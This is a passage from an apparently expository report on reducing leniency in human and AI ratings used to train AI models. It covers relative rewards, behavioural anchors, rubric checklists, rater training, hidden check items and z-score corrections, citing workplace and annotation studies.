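The lenient rater's ceiling remains, because the last two answers were already tied. The bottom two rows show a drawback of dividing by the standard deviation. A difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of six points, so a tiny error in the reward can become a strong training signal. The rule is less rigid than a forced distribution because it doesn't fix how many answers count as good. But unless all the rewards in a group are equal, some of its answers will be above average, however bad they are.

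Some algorithms subtract without dividing. Wang and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt and compared each reward with the average of the other three. For a group of n answers,

reward − average of the others = n / (n − 1) × (reward − average of the group)

This method preserves the size of the differences. The policy trained with it scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 58.6 with PPO, an older algorithm that trains another model to estimate the expected reward. The two methods also differed in other ways, including the number of answers per prompt, so relative rewards may not account for the whole gap.

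A judge can also compare the answers directly. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses this approach to train AI agents to handle private information. A model scores every pair of answers from −2 to 2, and each answer's reward is its average margin over the others. If each margin were the difference between two individual scores, this reward would equal the one in the formula above. Direct comparison avoids the ceiling on single scores, but the limit of 2 still caps large differences. It also requires more judgments, since eight answers form 28 pairs.

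Comparisons may be worth the extra work. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that reward models for robots matched human preferences better when they compared two attempts than when they scored each one. The correlation for the best small model was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.42 with scores.

Relative rewards provide no signal when every answer gets the same reward. Frick and colleagues excluded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong from their test of reward models, because choosing among those answers cannot improve the result. During training, a lenient judge can mistakenly give the same reward to right and wrong answers. If five of eight attempts at a task succeed but the judge passes all eight, every advantage is zero, and training does not favor the successes over the failures.

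## Do behavioural anchors and detailed rubrics help?

Clear descriptions of what each score means can spread ratings out and make them more informative. There is less evidence that they reduce leniency, and they can't stop someone who wants to give a high score. Developers still have good reason to try them, because comparing answers with each other doesn't produce the absolute scores needed to filter answers or set a minimum standard for safety.

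### How to build an anchored scale

A plain scale may offer only numbers, or words such as "poor" and "excellent", so raters have to decide for themselves what each point means. Behavioural anchors are concrete descriptions of performance attached to the points. In 1963 the psychologists Smith and Kendall published what became the standard way to write them:

1. People who know the job describe incidents in which someone did it especially well or badly.
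2. The designers sort the incidents into dimensions, such as planning or handling conflict, and define each dimension.
3. A separate group of judges sorts the incidents again. The designers drop any incident that too few judges, often fewer than 50% to 75%, put in its original dimension.
4. Judges rate how effective each remaining behaviour is, usually on a scale of five to nine points. The designers drop incidents whose ratings vary too much, for example those with a standard deviation above 1.5.
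5. The surviving incidents become anchors at the points that match their average ratings.

Suppose ten judges read that a manager interrupted an employee twice before hearing the complaint. If nine of them assign the incident to the "handling conflict" category and rate it 2 or 3 out of 7, it becomes an anchor near the bottom of that scale. If half rate it 2 and half rate it 6, the standard deviation is 2, which is too high for the incident to be useful as an anchor. The method keeps incidents that judges agree on, so a panel of judges who are all too generous will produce a generous scale.

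It also takes a lot of work. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) mentions a project on military officers that collected and analysed more than 3,000 incidents.

### What the workplace comparisons found

The results disappointed researchers. In 1980 Landy and Farr called for a moratorium on research into rating formats, after reviewing what Landy later recalled as hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. The National Research Council found that several reviews agreed that the format made very little difference as long as the dimensions and anchors were clear.

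Two problems weaken this conclusion. In some comparisons, researchers used Smith and Kendall's method to choose the dimensions for both scales, so they tested only whether printing the anchors on the form helps. In most comparisons, they also judged formats by how much leniency and halo the scores showed, which Murphy and Balzer found to be very poor indicators of accuracy.

Even the favourable results leave it unclear whether anchored scales make ratings more accurate. In a 1973 study of 537 department-store managers, anchored scales produced less leniency and halo than a form that asked how often each behaviour occurred, but the study had no independent standard to show which scores were closer to the truth.

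*Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) did measure accuracy. Borman randomly assigned 123 students to ten groups, which combined five rating formats with training or no training, and had them rate videotaped actors performing two jobs. Format affected accuracy, but no format was consistently best, because the results depended on the job. With only about 25 students per format, the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

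Raters may also need to learn how to use anchors. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, had students rate videotaped managers on seven-point anchored scales. Untrained students' ratings differed from the experts' by 1.36 points on average, compared with 0.89 for students who had spent an hour and a half learning the anchors.

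Very specific anchors can be hard to apply, because a manager's behaviour may match the anchors for both a 6 and a 2, or match neither. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, tried a looser design called frame-of-reference scales. These define each quality and give examples of effective and ineffective behaviour, but don't tie the examples to particular scores.

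They first compared two forms that an executive business course had used to collect feedback from its students' bosses and subordinates. The plain form covered 131 managers and the new one covered 190.

| Measure | Plain form | Form with definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by separate qualities | 19% | 31% |
| Variance explained by each role's overall view of the manager | 32% | 30% |
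| Error | 50% | 40% |
| Supervisors' average rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 3.95 |
| Average standard deviation of supervisors' ratings | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The new form seems to have widened the range of scores without lowering the average much. But the forms covered different managers in different years, so differences between the managers may explain some of the change.

The evidence on halo is mixed. Hoffman and colleagues report that the average correlation between qualities fell from 0.58 to 0.40, but this average ignores minus signs. Ten of the 21 correlations on the plain form were negative, which halo would not produce. When the signs are kept, the average rises from 0.28 to 0.36. The share of variance that came from each role's overall view barely changed.

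Their laboratory experiment is more informative because it compared students' ratings with target scores agreed on by three experts. They randomly assigned 151 students to use the new scale, an ordinary scale with frame-of-reference training, or the ordinary scale without training. All of them watched two videotaped managers. On a measure of how well raters recovered each manager's strengths and weaknesses, students scored 1.03 with the new scale, 0.92 with training and 0.62 with the ordinary scale alone. The ordinary scale also included definitions, so the new scale's gain over it came from the examples.

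The experiment also measured how far each student's overall average rating was from the experts', which is the part of accuracy closest to leniency and severity. The average distance was 0.63 points with the new scale, 0.56 with training and 0.71 with neither. The study describes the improvement from the new scale as significant, but its published averages and standard deviations imply that a gap this small could easily be due to chance. Examples clearly helped raters tell strengths from weaknesses, but it is unclear whether they helped raters get the overall level right.

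### New labels in an online labour market

The online labour market described earlier provides better evidence that wording can change scores. For 90 days in 2018, the platform added an optional question to the private feedback form that clients fill in after a job. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* reports that the platform randomly assigned clients to different versions of the question, and that about 10,000 clients completed each version.

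| Answer choices, from lowest to highest | Average, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The numbers 0 to 5 | 4.59 |
| Six labels from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Six labels from "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

Clients gave the top score 80.6% of the time when the scale used numbers, and at most 35.8% when it used any set of labels. The number and adjective versions asked exactly the same question, so the answer choices must have caused the difference between those two.

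The designers had put three of the six labels on the positive side so that clients could be kind to most freelancers and still single out the best. This made the ratings more useful. Freelancers whom a client called the best they had hired were 56% more likely than average to be rehired by that client, compared with 18% for those who got a 5 on the numeric scale. Part of this gap is expected, since a top grade given to fewer people should pick out a stronger group. But clients using the numeric scale almost never rehired anyone they scored below 5, so that scale did little more than separate failures from everyone else.

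The labels mainly kept ratings from bunching at the top of the scale. The lower averages don't prove that clients became less lenient, because "Phenomenal" doesn't mean the same thing as four stars. Clients still rated more than 80% of freelancers "above average" or better compared with others they had hired. A few terrible hires could lower the average enough to make that accurate, but it's more likely that many clients were still being generous.

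The ratings did not visibly drift upwards during the 90 days. However, clients who gave many ratings slowly became more generous, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. This increase matters more for AI training, where one annotator may score hundreds of answers.

### OpenAI's guide for rating summaries

OpenAI gave the people who rated its AI-written summaries a guide with behavioural anchors. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reproduce the guide, which described scores of 1, 4 and 7 for each quality. For coherence, a summary got a 7 if it was "perfectly clear", a 4 if mistakes or confusing phrasing made it a bit hard to understand, and a 1 if it was impossible to understand. For accuracy, the guide capped the score at 5 if the summary included anything, however small, that the article did not support.

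Most raters still gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. The anchors may have failed to make raters distinguish good summaries from excellent ones. Or they may have worked, and most of the summaries really were clear and accurate, which isn't hard to achieve in a few sentences about a news story. To find out, OpenAI would have needed a second group of raters using a scale without anchors, and experts to check the summaries against the articles.

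The wording of the anchors probably contributed to the bunching. Any factual error capped the accuracy score at 5, and a summary without errors or misleading implications deserved a 7, so there was little reason to give a 6. The highest anchors also described an absence of faults, so a rater who skimmed the summary and missed a mistake would give a 7, as would a rater who read carefully and found nothing wrong. The instructions for overall quality had the same weakness, because they told raters to give a high score if it was hard to find ways to improve the summary, and careless reading makes such improvements harder to find.

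AI judges can get similar instructions. A prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reserves the top score of 5 for answers with no notable flaw. This should reduce 5s given casually, but a judge that overlooks a flaw will still give a 5.

### Checklists as rewards

Since 2025 many researchers have replaced general scales with lists of specific criteria, called rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, says the most detailed rubrics are used to judge "whether" an answer does something instead of "how much". For example, OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 medical conversations, and an AI judge checks their answers against about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians.

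Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checklists to train a policy. For each medical or scientific question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. In the simplest version, an AI judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counted for 0.9.

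A checklist makes the standard explicit, but an answer with a dangerous mistake can still score highly. For example, one question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its seven criteria include using the right formula, recommending about 150 units over four hours, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the acidity at first. Under the rubric's weights, an answer that met every criterion except the recommended dose would get a reward of 0.81.

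In another version, which worked best overall, the judge read all the criteria and then gave a single score from 1 to 10. The table shows how policies trained in different ways performed on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

| What the judge saw before giving a score from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
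| AI-written criteria, produced without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, produced from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answers, which alone raised the result by 7.8 points. Turning them into criteria added another 4.2. Criteria written without a reference answer were barely better than a reference answer with no criteria. HealthBench also scores answers with checklists, so it may favour policies trained on checklists. On a multiple-choice science test, the relative improvement over plain scores was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench in the main experiment.

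Criteria have to fit the question. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one generic list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", and it did worse than the prompt-specific lists. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that an AI judge chose the better of two answers 83% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 54% with AI-written ones, which is close to guessing. People also struggled with the AI-written rubrics.

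Even good criteria can't settle every disagreement between raters. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more often about law and science than about art and daily life. A model trained to write rubrics from these judgements picked the preferred report in 65.7% of new pairs.

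The evidence on halo and other biases is also mixed. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that six AI judges with rubrics gave almost the same average score to short answers (0.875) as to answers more than twice as long (0.868). This suggests that they rewarded the criteria an answer covered rather than its length, though the short and long answers came from different models, which may not have been equally good. But *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) warns that judges scoring several criteria tend to give them all similar scores and overlook qualities that the rubric doesn't mention.

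### Do checklists reduce leniency?

Checklists don't remove leniency, but they change the form it takes. A lenient judge can no longer give a 7 instead of a 5, but can mark a criterion as met when it isn't. Suppose the judge never misses a criterion that the answer meets, and wrongly accepts a share f of those it doesn't meet. If all criteria have the same weight, the expected score is

score = f + (1 − f) × share of criteria really met

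This has the same form as the earlier model of a lenient rater, with an offset of f and a slope of 1 − f. If f is 0.2, answers that really meet 50% and 80% of the criteria score 0.60 and 0.84. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24, but the better answer still scores higher, and the offset cancels when training compares answers to the same prompt. The offset doesn't cancel if the judge accepts unmet criteria more often in confident or polished answers. Checklists also have a ceiling, because two answers that meet every criterion get the same reward even if one is much better.

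None of these training studies isolates an effect on leniency. Gunjal and colleagues measured how good the trained policies were and how well judges ranked answers, and leniency applied equally to all answers would affect neither measure. An experiment on leniency would need to have raters score the same answers with and without the anchors, then compare both sets of scores with an independent standard.

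*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) comes close to the first half of this design. Language models rated political positions without definitions and then with them, and the definitions improved agreement between the models. However, models that agree more closely could still all be too lenient.

Rubrics don't guarantee that scores are at the right level either. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), AI graders with rubrics tended to give essays lower scores than human graders did. The AI graders might have been too severe, or the human graders might have been too lenient.

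### Rewriting a helpfulness scale

A developer might ask annotators to rate an answer's helpfulness from 1 ("not helpful") to 5 ("very helpful"). The table lists possible anchors for this scale, with examples for a user who asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper.

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main advice is wrong, harmful or off the topic | Recommends chlorine bleach, which damages wool |
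| 2 | The main advice is right, but the user must correct or add something before using it | Recommends a suitable detergent but doesn't say to use cool water |
| 3 | The user can follow the answer as it stands | Says to blot the stain, then wash it gently in cool water with wool detergent |
| 4 | As for 3, and it deals with a likely complication, which the annotator names | Also explains what to do if the stain has already dried |
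| 5 | As for 4, and an expert would use it as a model answer, for a reason the annotator gives | Also says when to stop and take the jumper to a cleaner, and is still short and easy to follow |

As in the labour market, there is room above "acceptable", so a merely competent answer gets a 3. Unlike in OpenAI's guide, an answer doesn't get the top score just because the judge found no fault in it. These anchors are a first draft. Under Smith and Kendall's method, the developer would give judges many example answers without their scores and keep only those that the judges placed consistently on the scale.

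Anchors like these can clarify unclear standards. That should also reduce inflation in Golman and Bhatia's model, where scores rise because annotators are in doubt and dislike underrating more than overrating. Suppose an annotator's doubt has two independent sources, what the scale means (a standard deviation of 0.8 points) and whether the answer is right (0.6), which combine to a standard deviation of 1. If underrating is twice as bad for the annotator as overrating, the best score for the annotator to give is 0.43 points too high. Perfect anchors would remove the first source of doubt and cut the inflation to 0.26 points. The rest would remain, because a description of a correct answer doesn't tell the annotator whether this one is correct.

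Anchors can't remove a motive to inflate. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* argues that precise labels make deliberate inflation less comfortable, because giving a mediocre freelancer five stars has become normal, but calling them the best you have ever hired is plainly untrue. The experiment's results fit this argument, but they would also fit if clients had no wish to inflate and took five stars to mean "acceptable". Telling clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score hardly changed the average (3.78 instead of 3.76). This suggests that a wish to protect freelancers wasn't the main reason for high scores on that question, unless clients ignored or didn't believe the notice.

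Requiring annotators to explain each 4 or 5 could help, because high scores would take more work and reviewers could check the explanations. But it could also lead annotators to give excellent answers a 3 to avoid writing an explanation.

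## Does training the raters help?

Training makes raters more accurate when it shows them what good and bad work looks like and lets them practise with feedback. Warning them about leniency and halo changes the pattern of their scores but doesn't reliably make the scores more accurate. Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from students rating videotaped managers, though there is reason to think paid annotators would benefit too.

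### Two kinds of training session

In rater error training, instructors describe leniency, halo and similar rating patterns and ask raters to avoid them. In the 1940s a session could be little more than definitions and a warning. Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, gives raters shared standards, practice at rating, and feedback on how their ratings compare with target scores.

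*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) tested a version of each and printed the trainers' scripts. Both sessions lasted about 90 minutes and used the same two practice videos, in which a manager talks to a difficult subordinate. Trainees rated each manager from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as resolving conflict and establishing rapport.

In the error session, the trainer introduced the first manager as a very good interviewer. This was deliberately misleading, because experts had rated him anywhere from 3.3 to 6.1, depending on the quality being rated. The trainer wrote everyone's ratings on a flip chart, asked people who had scored him high or low on everything why they had done so, and explained the halo effect. The trainer also explained central tendency to people who had mostly given 3s, 4s and 5s. After the second video, the group discussed leniency, severity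 and the habit of judging one person by comparison with the last.

The trainer identified errors from the pattern of the scores, a method that can mislead. Experts had given the second manager between 1.5 and 2.8 on every quality, so a trainee who gave him a 2 for everything would have been nearly right. Those ratings would still have matched the script's description of halo.

The accuracy session was a form of frame-of-reference training. The trainer compared a job to a pie cut into pieces, then described what managers do at each level of the five scales. For example, a manager who controls an interview well states its purpose and comes prepared. After each video, trainees had to name the behaviour behind their ratings, and the group used the anchors to decide how effective that behaviour was. The trainer used the experts' scores to guide the discussion but didn't read them out.

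### Why error training disappointed

Researchers rarely checked whether reducing leniency and halo also made ratings more accurate. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, counts only three published studies of error training before 1981 that measured accuracy or validity. In two of them, Borman reduced halo without clearly improving either. In the third, Bernardin and Pence (1980) reduced both leniency and halo, but the ratings became less accurate.

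Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to four equal groups, who then rated six more videos. The target scores were the average ratings of 14 experts.

| Training | Average distance from experts' scores | Correlation with experts' scores | Halo | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
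| Both, in the same 90 minutes | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Distance and leniency are in points on the seven-point scale. The correlation measures how well students ordered the six managers on each quality. Halo is how much more strongly the students' scores for different qualities correlated than the experts' did, on a transformed scale where 0 means no difference.

Error training almost eliminated halo, but it didn't make the students less lenient or bring their scores significantly closer to the experts'. Accuracy training eliminated the average leniency and brought the students' scores closest to the experts', even though much of the halo remained. Adding error training to accuracy training lowered the correlation with the experts' scores from 0.84 to 0.77. It also moved the students' scores further from the experts', but that difference could be due to chance.

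Pulakos concludes that error training had no overall effect on accuracy, but students who received it put the managers in a more accurate order than untrained students did. This matters for AI because a reward model depends more on the order of answers than on the overall level of their scores. The difference may have come from practice, since the error group had already used the scales twice and the untrained group never had.

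Bernardin and Pence argue that error training reduces accuracy because it teaches raters a "response set", a habit of giving lower scores and varying them more from one quality to the next so that they look right. Several students in the combined group told Pulakos that they had deliberately spread out their ratings to avoid errors, though they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly. The combined group may also have had too much to absorb, because its session covered twice as much material in the same time.

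Annotators could pick up the same habit. Someone just warned about halo might lower the helpfulness score of a correct answer so that it differs from the correctness score. Someone told to use the whole scale might invent a gap between two equally good answers. Gaps invented at random add noise, but if annotators use style to decide which answer gets the lower score, the reward model will learn to reward style.

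### How much does frame-of-reference training help?

Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found that frame-of-reference training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and found a smaller gain of 0.50. If accuracy follows a normal curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the 1994 estimate and 69% by the 2012 estimate.

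How much training helps depends on how accuracy is measured. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest improvements on Borman's measure, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts'. This measure ignores any constant the rater adds to every score, so it is a more useful guide for AI training than the distance between the rater's scores and the experts'.

The evidence that training corrects the overall level of scores is less consistent. In Pulakos's experiment, training reduced leniency significantly on only two of the five qualities. Stamoulis reports that frame-of-reference training improved three of Cronbach's four parts of accuracy, but does not list the overall level among them. Hoffman's laboratory experiment, described earlier, found only a small improvement in level, which could have been due to chance.

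Training may instead correct leniency specifically towards poor work. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) pooled four studies, including Hoffman's, in which 471 students at three universities, of whom 302 had received frame-of-reference training, watched one weak and one strong manager. Trained and untrained students gave the strong manager similar ratings, but untrained students rated the weak manager higher on five of six scales.

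The difference between the two managers accounted for 55% of the variance in the trained students' scores and 34% in the untrained students'. Training seems to have raised the slope described earlier, which would help a reward model more than a uniform fall in scores.

Training did not reduce halo, the overlap between ratings of different qualities. The average correlation between qualities was 0.42 in the trained group and 0.39 in the untrained group. Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained students had no practice video, which might explain why they rated the weak manager more generously. With only two managers, their other traits, such as age or attractiveness, could also have affected the results.

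Most of these experiments share limitations. The raters are usually students who watch short videos and rate them straight away, so the results provide little evidence about whether the training lasts. Experts decide what the right scores are. Evidence from real workplaces, where training would also have to overcome a manager's reasons for inflating ratings, is scarce.

This last problem means the experiments apply better to annotation than to management. Like the students, annotators judge strangers' work shortly after seeing it and have no relationship to protect.

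### Practice and feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines explanations, practice and feedback, and most studies compare the whole package with a control group that gets very little training. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated the parts and used a more demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Explanations of what to look for brought raters into closer agreement but didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

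A developer who measured only agreement would therefore have counted the explanations as a success. *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), a meta-analysis of training in how to judge other people, found that how people were trained mattered more than how long they were trained. A longer briefing is unlikely to make up for a lack of practice.

Exam marking is more like annotation than management is, because markers, like annotators, score many separate pieces of work. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, gave newly trained markers immediate feedback on about a quarter of the answers they scored. In two experiments, these markers became more accurate than markers who received no feedback. A form listing an answer's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation of the correct score.

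Attali's method also takes little extra effort to run. A group of markers score and comment on certain answers as part of their normal work, and everyone else who scores those answers then sees a summary of the group's scores and comments.

### What carries over to AI annotators

Annotators are easier to train in this way than managers. A manager may rate a handful of people once a year, but an annotator can judge dozens of answers in a day and get feedback on each within seconds. For questions with checkable answers, the developer can also base the target ratings on facts instead of expert opinion.

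Some of the benefit may not carry over to annotators. Pulakos designed her accuracy training partly to help raters notice and remember what a manager did. Annotators can reread an answer while they score it, so they need less help remembering it. They still need to know what counts as a good answer and how to find mistakes.

Raters would probably benefit most from practice at spotting mistakes. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers missed far more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. A developer could give annotators confident answers with planted errors, have them score each one, and then show them what they missed. The gains on weak managers suggest this might work, but they come from a different setting.

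Some projects already teach annotators about the faults of AI systems. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how well AI can do freelance projects, required its evaluators to study videos and documents on common failures in AI-generated work. McCusker and Hauenstein's results suggest that such material would improve accuracy more if evaluators also practised on examples and received feedback on their mistakes.

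Raters still need training when they share a rubric. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviews of 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent had conducted. The reviewers used the same detailed rubric, but two who scored the same batches still differed in severity by 0.79 standard deviations, nearly as much as the strict and accurate raters in the earlier example.

Discussing difficult cases may help raters agree. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students marked up contributions to French public consultations. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss difficult cases and the fifth received a report. A measure of disagreement then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. There was no comparison group, so practice may explain some or all of the drop.

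Contact with annotators can also improve their training. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which one group of annotators had a chat channel and weekly meetings with the researchers, while another had only tutorials and written guidelines. The researchers used the first group's comments to revise the second group's materials, since the second group had no way to say what was unclear.

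Training also has to match the rating form annotators will use. In a later experiment, Pulakos found that raters agreed more when they had trained on the kind of scale they then used. If a developer replaces a five-point scale with a checklist, annotators who trained on the old scale may need to practise again.

### Entry tests and hidden check items

Many projects test annotators before they start and check them as they work. The five projects in the table cover different tasks. *SafeTutors* (2026) assesses the safety of AI tutors, *MultiProSE* (2025) labels propaganda and emotion in Arabic texts, and *MultiWorldBench* (2026) evaluates videos. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) rates AI feedback on fiction, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collects people's preferences between AI answers.

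| Project | Before the main work | During the main work |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeTutors* | Ten-item test; 24 of 33 crowd workers passed | – |
| *MultiProSE* | Test with a 70% pass mark; the best 3 of 15 candidates got the job | About 400 texts with known labels; annotators heard about their mistakes |
| *MultiWorldBench* | 30 practice items, with a review of mistakes | Inspection of 20% of each batch; another annotator redid it if over 10% of those were wrong |
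| *Help Me Write a Story* | Tutorial, then a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated | Checks on agreement and speed after each batch; new annotators redid about 360 responses |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | Training phase with attention tests | Written reasons for 28% of choices; the project removed more than 350 people overall |

These figures show how many people or responses failed the checks, but not whether the checks improved the data. Finding out would require randomly assigning annotators to different kinds of training and comparing their ratings with an independent standard.

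Short tests also misclassify many annotators. Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no items and a pass mark of eight. An annotator who guesses has a 5% chance of passing, one who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. A longer test, or continued checks during the work, would separate these annotators better.

Continued checks can also detect leniency that develops after an entry test. In the online labour market described earlier, clients became more generous as they gave more ratings.

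Hidden check items, also called golden questions, have known answers and are mixed into the normal work by a developer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds in an experiment with 90 online annotators. One kind was an ordinary-looking pair of answers with a clear winner. The other contained an obvious instruction, such as to select the first option.

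The researchers compared the accuracy of annotators who got every check item right with that of annotators who missed at least one, using the remaining pairs. The gap was larger when the check items were disguised than when they were obvious instructions. An obvious instruction catches people who aren't reading, but someone can follow it and still judge everything else carelessly.

Liu and colleagues used a reward model to find pairs with a clear winner, keeping those with the most confident predictions. In most of the six datasets they examined, the predictions matched the human choice in over 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then review the selection. Expert review is important because a prediction may be confident only because one answer is full of jargon, and an annotator who sees through the jargon would then fail the check.

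They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred check items. Their theory explains why a developer who pays a bonus for passing needs so many. If annotators' effort stayed the same, more items would quickly make the result almost certain. But annotators can respond to a more reliable test by working only just hard enough to pass, so luck still matters. Even with the best-designed bonus, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

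1 / √(n × log n)

where n is the number of check items. By this formula, going from 25 items to 100 reduces the variance by about 58%.

Comparing pairs of answers can't reveal leniency, so a developer who collects scores needs to check annotators on items with known scores. Suppose an annotator's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Over 16 check items, the average random error would have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, so leniency of half a point would begin to be detectable. The items should include mediocre answers, because even a very lenient annotator can't overrate an answer that deserves the top score.

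### Whose standard do raters learn?

Training people towards a target score may teach them the developer's taste. This effect would be intentional, since Bernardin and Buckley wanted raters to replace their personal standards with the organisation's. *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes* describes an experiment in which people rated professors. Training made their ratings more accurate, but trained raters' own idea of a good professor also changed more than untrained raters' did.

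In workplace studies where experts set both the standard that raters learn and the scores that define accuracy, some of the improvement may be conformity to the experts.

The objection to training raters is strongest where there is no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data typically has no "true label", because annotators can legitimately want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that the quality people care about most may depend on what catches their attention. If a developer corrected annotators' scores for a greeting, the data would look more consistent but mainly record the developer's preference.

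Developers can avoid much of this by giving feedback only on questions of fact. An annotator who learns that chlorine bleach damages wool, for example, has become more accurate. Style is a matter of taste, so a developer who wants brief answers rather than chatty ones should say so in the guidelines, where others can see and dispute it, instead of training annotators to prefer brevity and presenting their ratings as what people like.

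Reviewers can also check raters' effort without correcting their taste. The attention tests and written reasons in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* let reviewers look for careless work, copied text and suspected AI-written explanations without requiring raters to make a particular choice. Reviewers could still be quicker to call a reason poor when they disagree with it, so ideally they should judge it without knowing which answer the rater chose.

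Feedback can also pass on mistakes that aren't matters of taste. In Attali's method, the targets come from other raters, so if those raters overrate polished answers by a point, newcomers will learn to do the same. Raters will then agree more but be less accurate. A developer can prevent this by including questions with known answers and answers with planted mistakes, because their targets don't depend on anyone's rating.

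## Can lenient ratings be corrected afterwards, or replaced by AI judges?

A developer can remove much of the difference between strict and lenient raters after collecting the ratings, as long as the raters scored some of the same answers. This correction cannot detect leniency that all the raters share, and it may erase a sound judgement that only the strict raters made. AI judges have similar faults. In one large test on essays, they differed in severity far more than trained people did, although their severity is easier to measure because every AI judge can score every essay.

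### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction turns each score into a z-score:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

GRPO applies the same calculation to the rewards for one prompt. If the three raters in the first example score the same four answers, the calculation makes the strict and accurate raters' scores identical. It also removes the lenient rater's extra two points, but answers C and D still tie.

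The method fails when some raters are given better work than others. In the table, the lenient rater scores the two weaker answers and the strict rater scores the two stronger ones. The last two columns show the result when two accurate raters split the answers the same way.

| Answer | True quality | Lenient and strict raters | Their z-scores | Two accurate raters | Their z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
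| A | 3 | 5 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 6 | 5 | +1 | 6 | +1 |

With the lenient and strict raters, the correction helps a little, since B no longer beats D, but B still ranks above C. With the accurate raters, the original scores are perfect and the correction makes them wrong. The formula attributes a high average entirely to the rater's generosity, although good answers can also produce one.

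Random assignment reduces this problem. If answer quality has a standard deviation of 1.12, as in the example, the average quality of the answers each rater scores varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.56 for four random answers and 0.11 for 100.

*ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, used z-scores because some raters might be more generous than others even if they agreed on which system was best. Its raters scored five answers to each question, so each rater saw the same mix of sources. But a z-score compares an answer with all the answers that rater scored, so it doesn't directly measure how the rater ranked the five answers to one question.

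### What happened in machine translation

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) asks annotators to rate competing translation systems from 0 to 100. It began standardising the annotators' scores in 2017. Almost every batch of 100 sentences then included translations from every system, so a lenient annotator helped them all about equally. From 2019, WMT also had annotators rate sentences within whole documents, and many of these batches could not cover every system.

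*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows that the z-score for a given rating depends on the other ratings in the batch. In a batch of four sentences scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 has a z-score of 0. The same 50 has a z-score of 0.39 if the batch is scored 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if it is scored 25, 50, 75 and 100. A system can therefore gain from appearing beside a bad translation and lose from appearing beside a human one.

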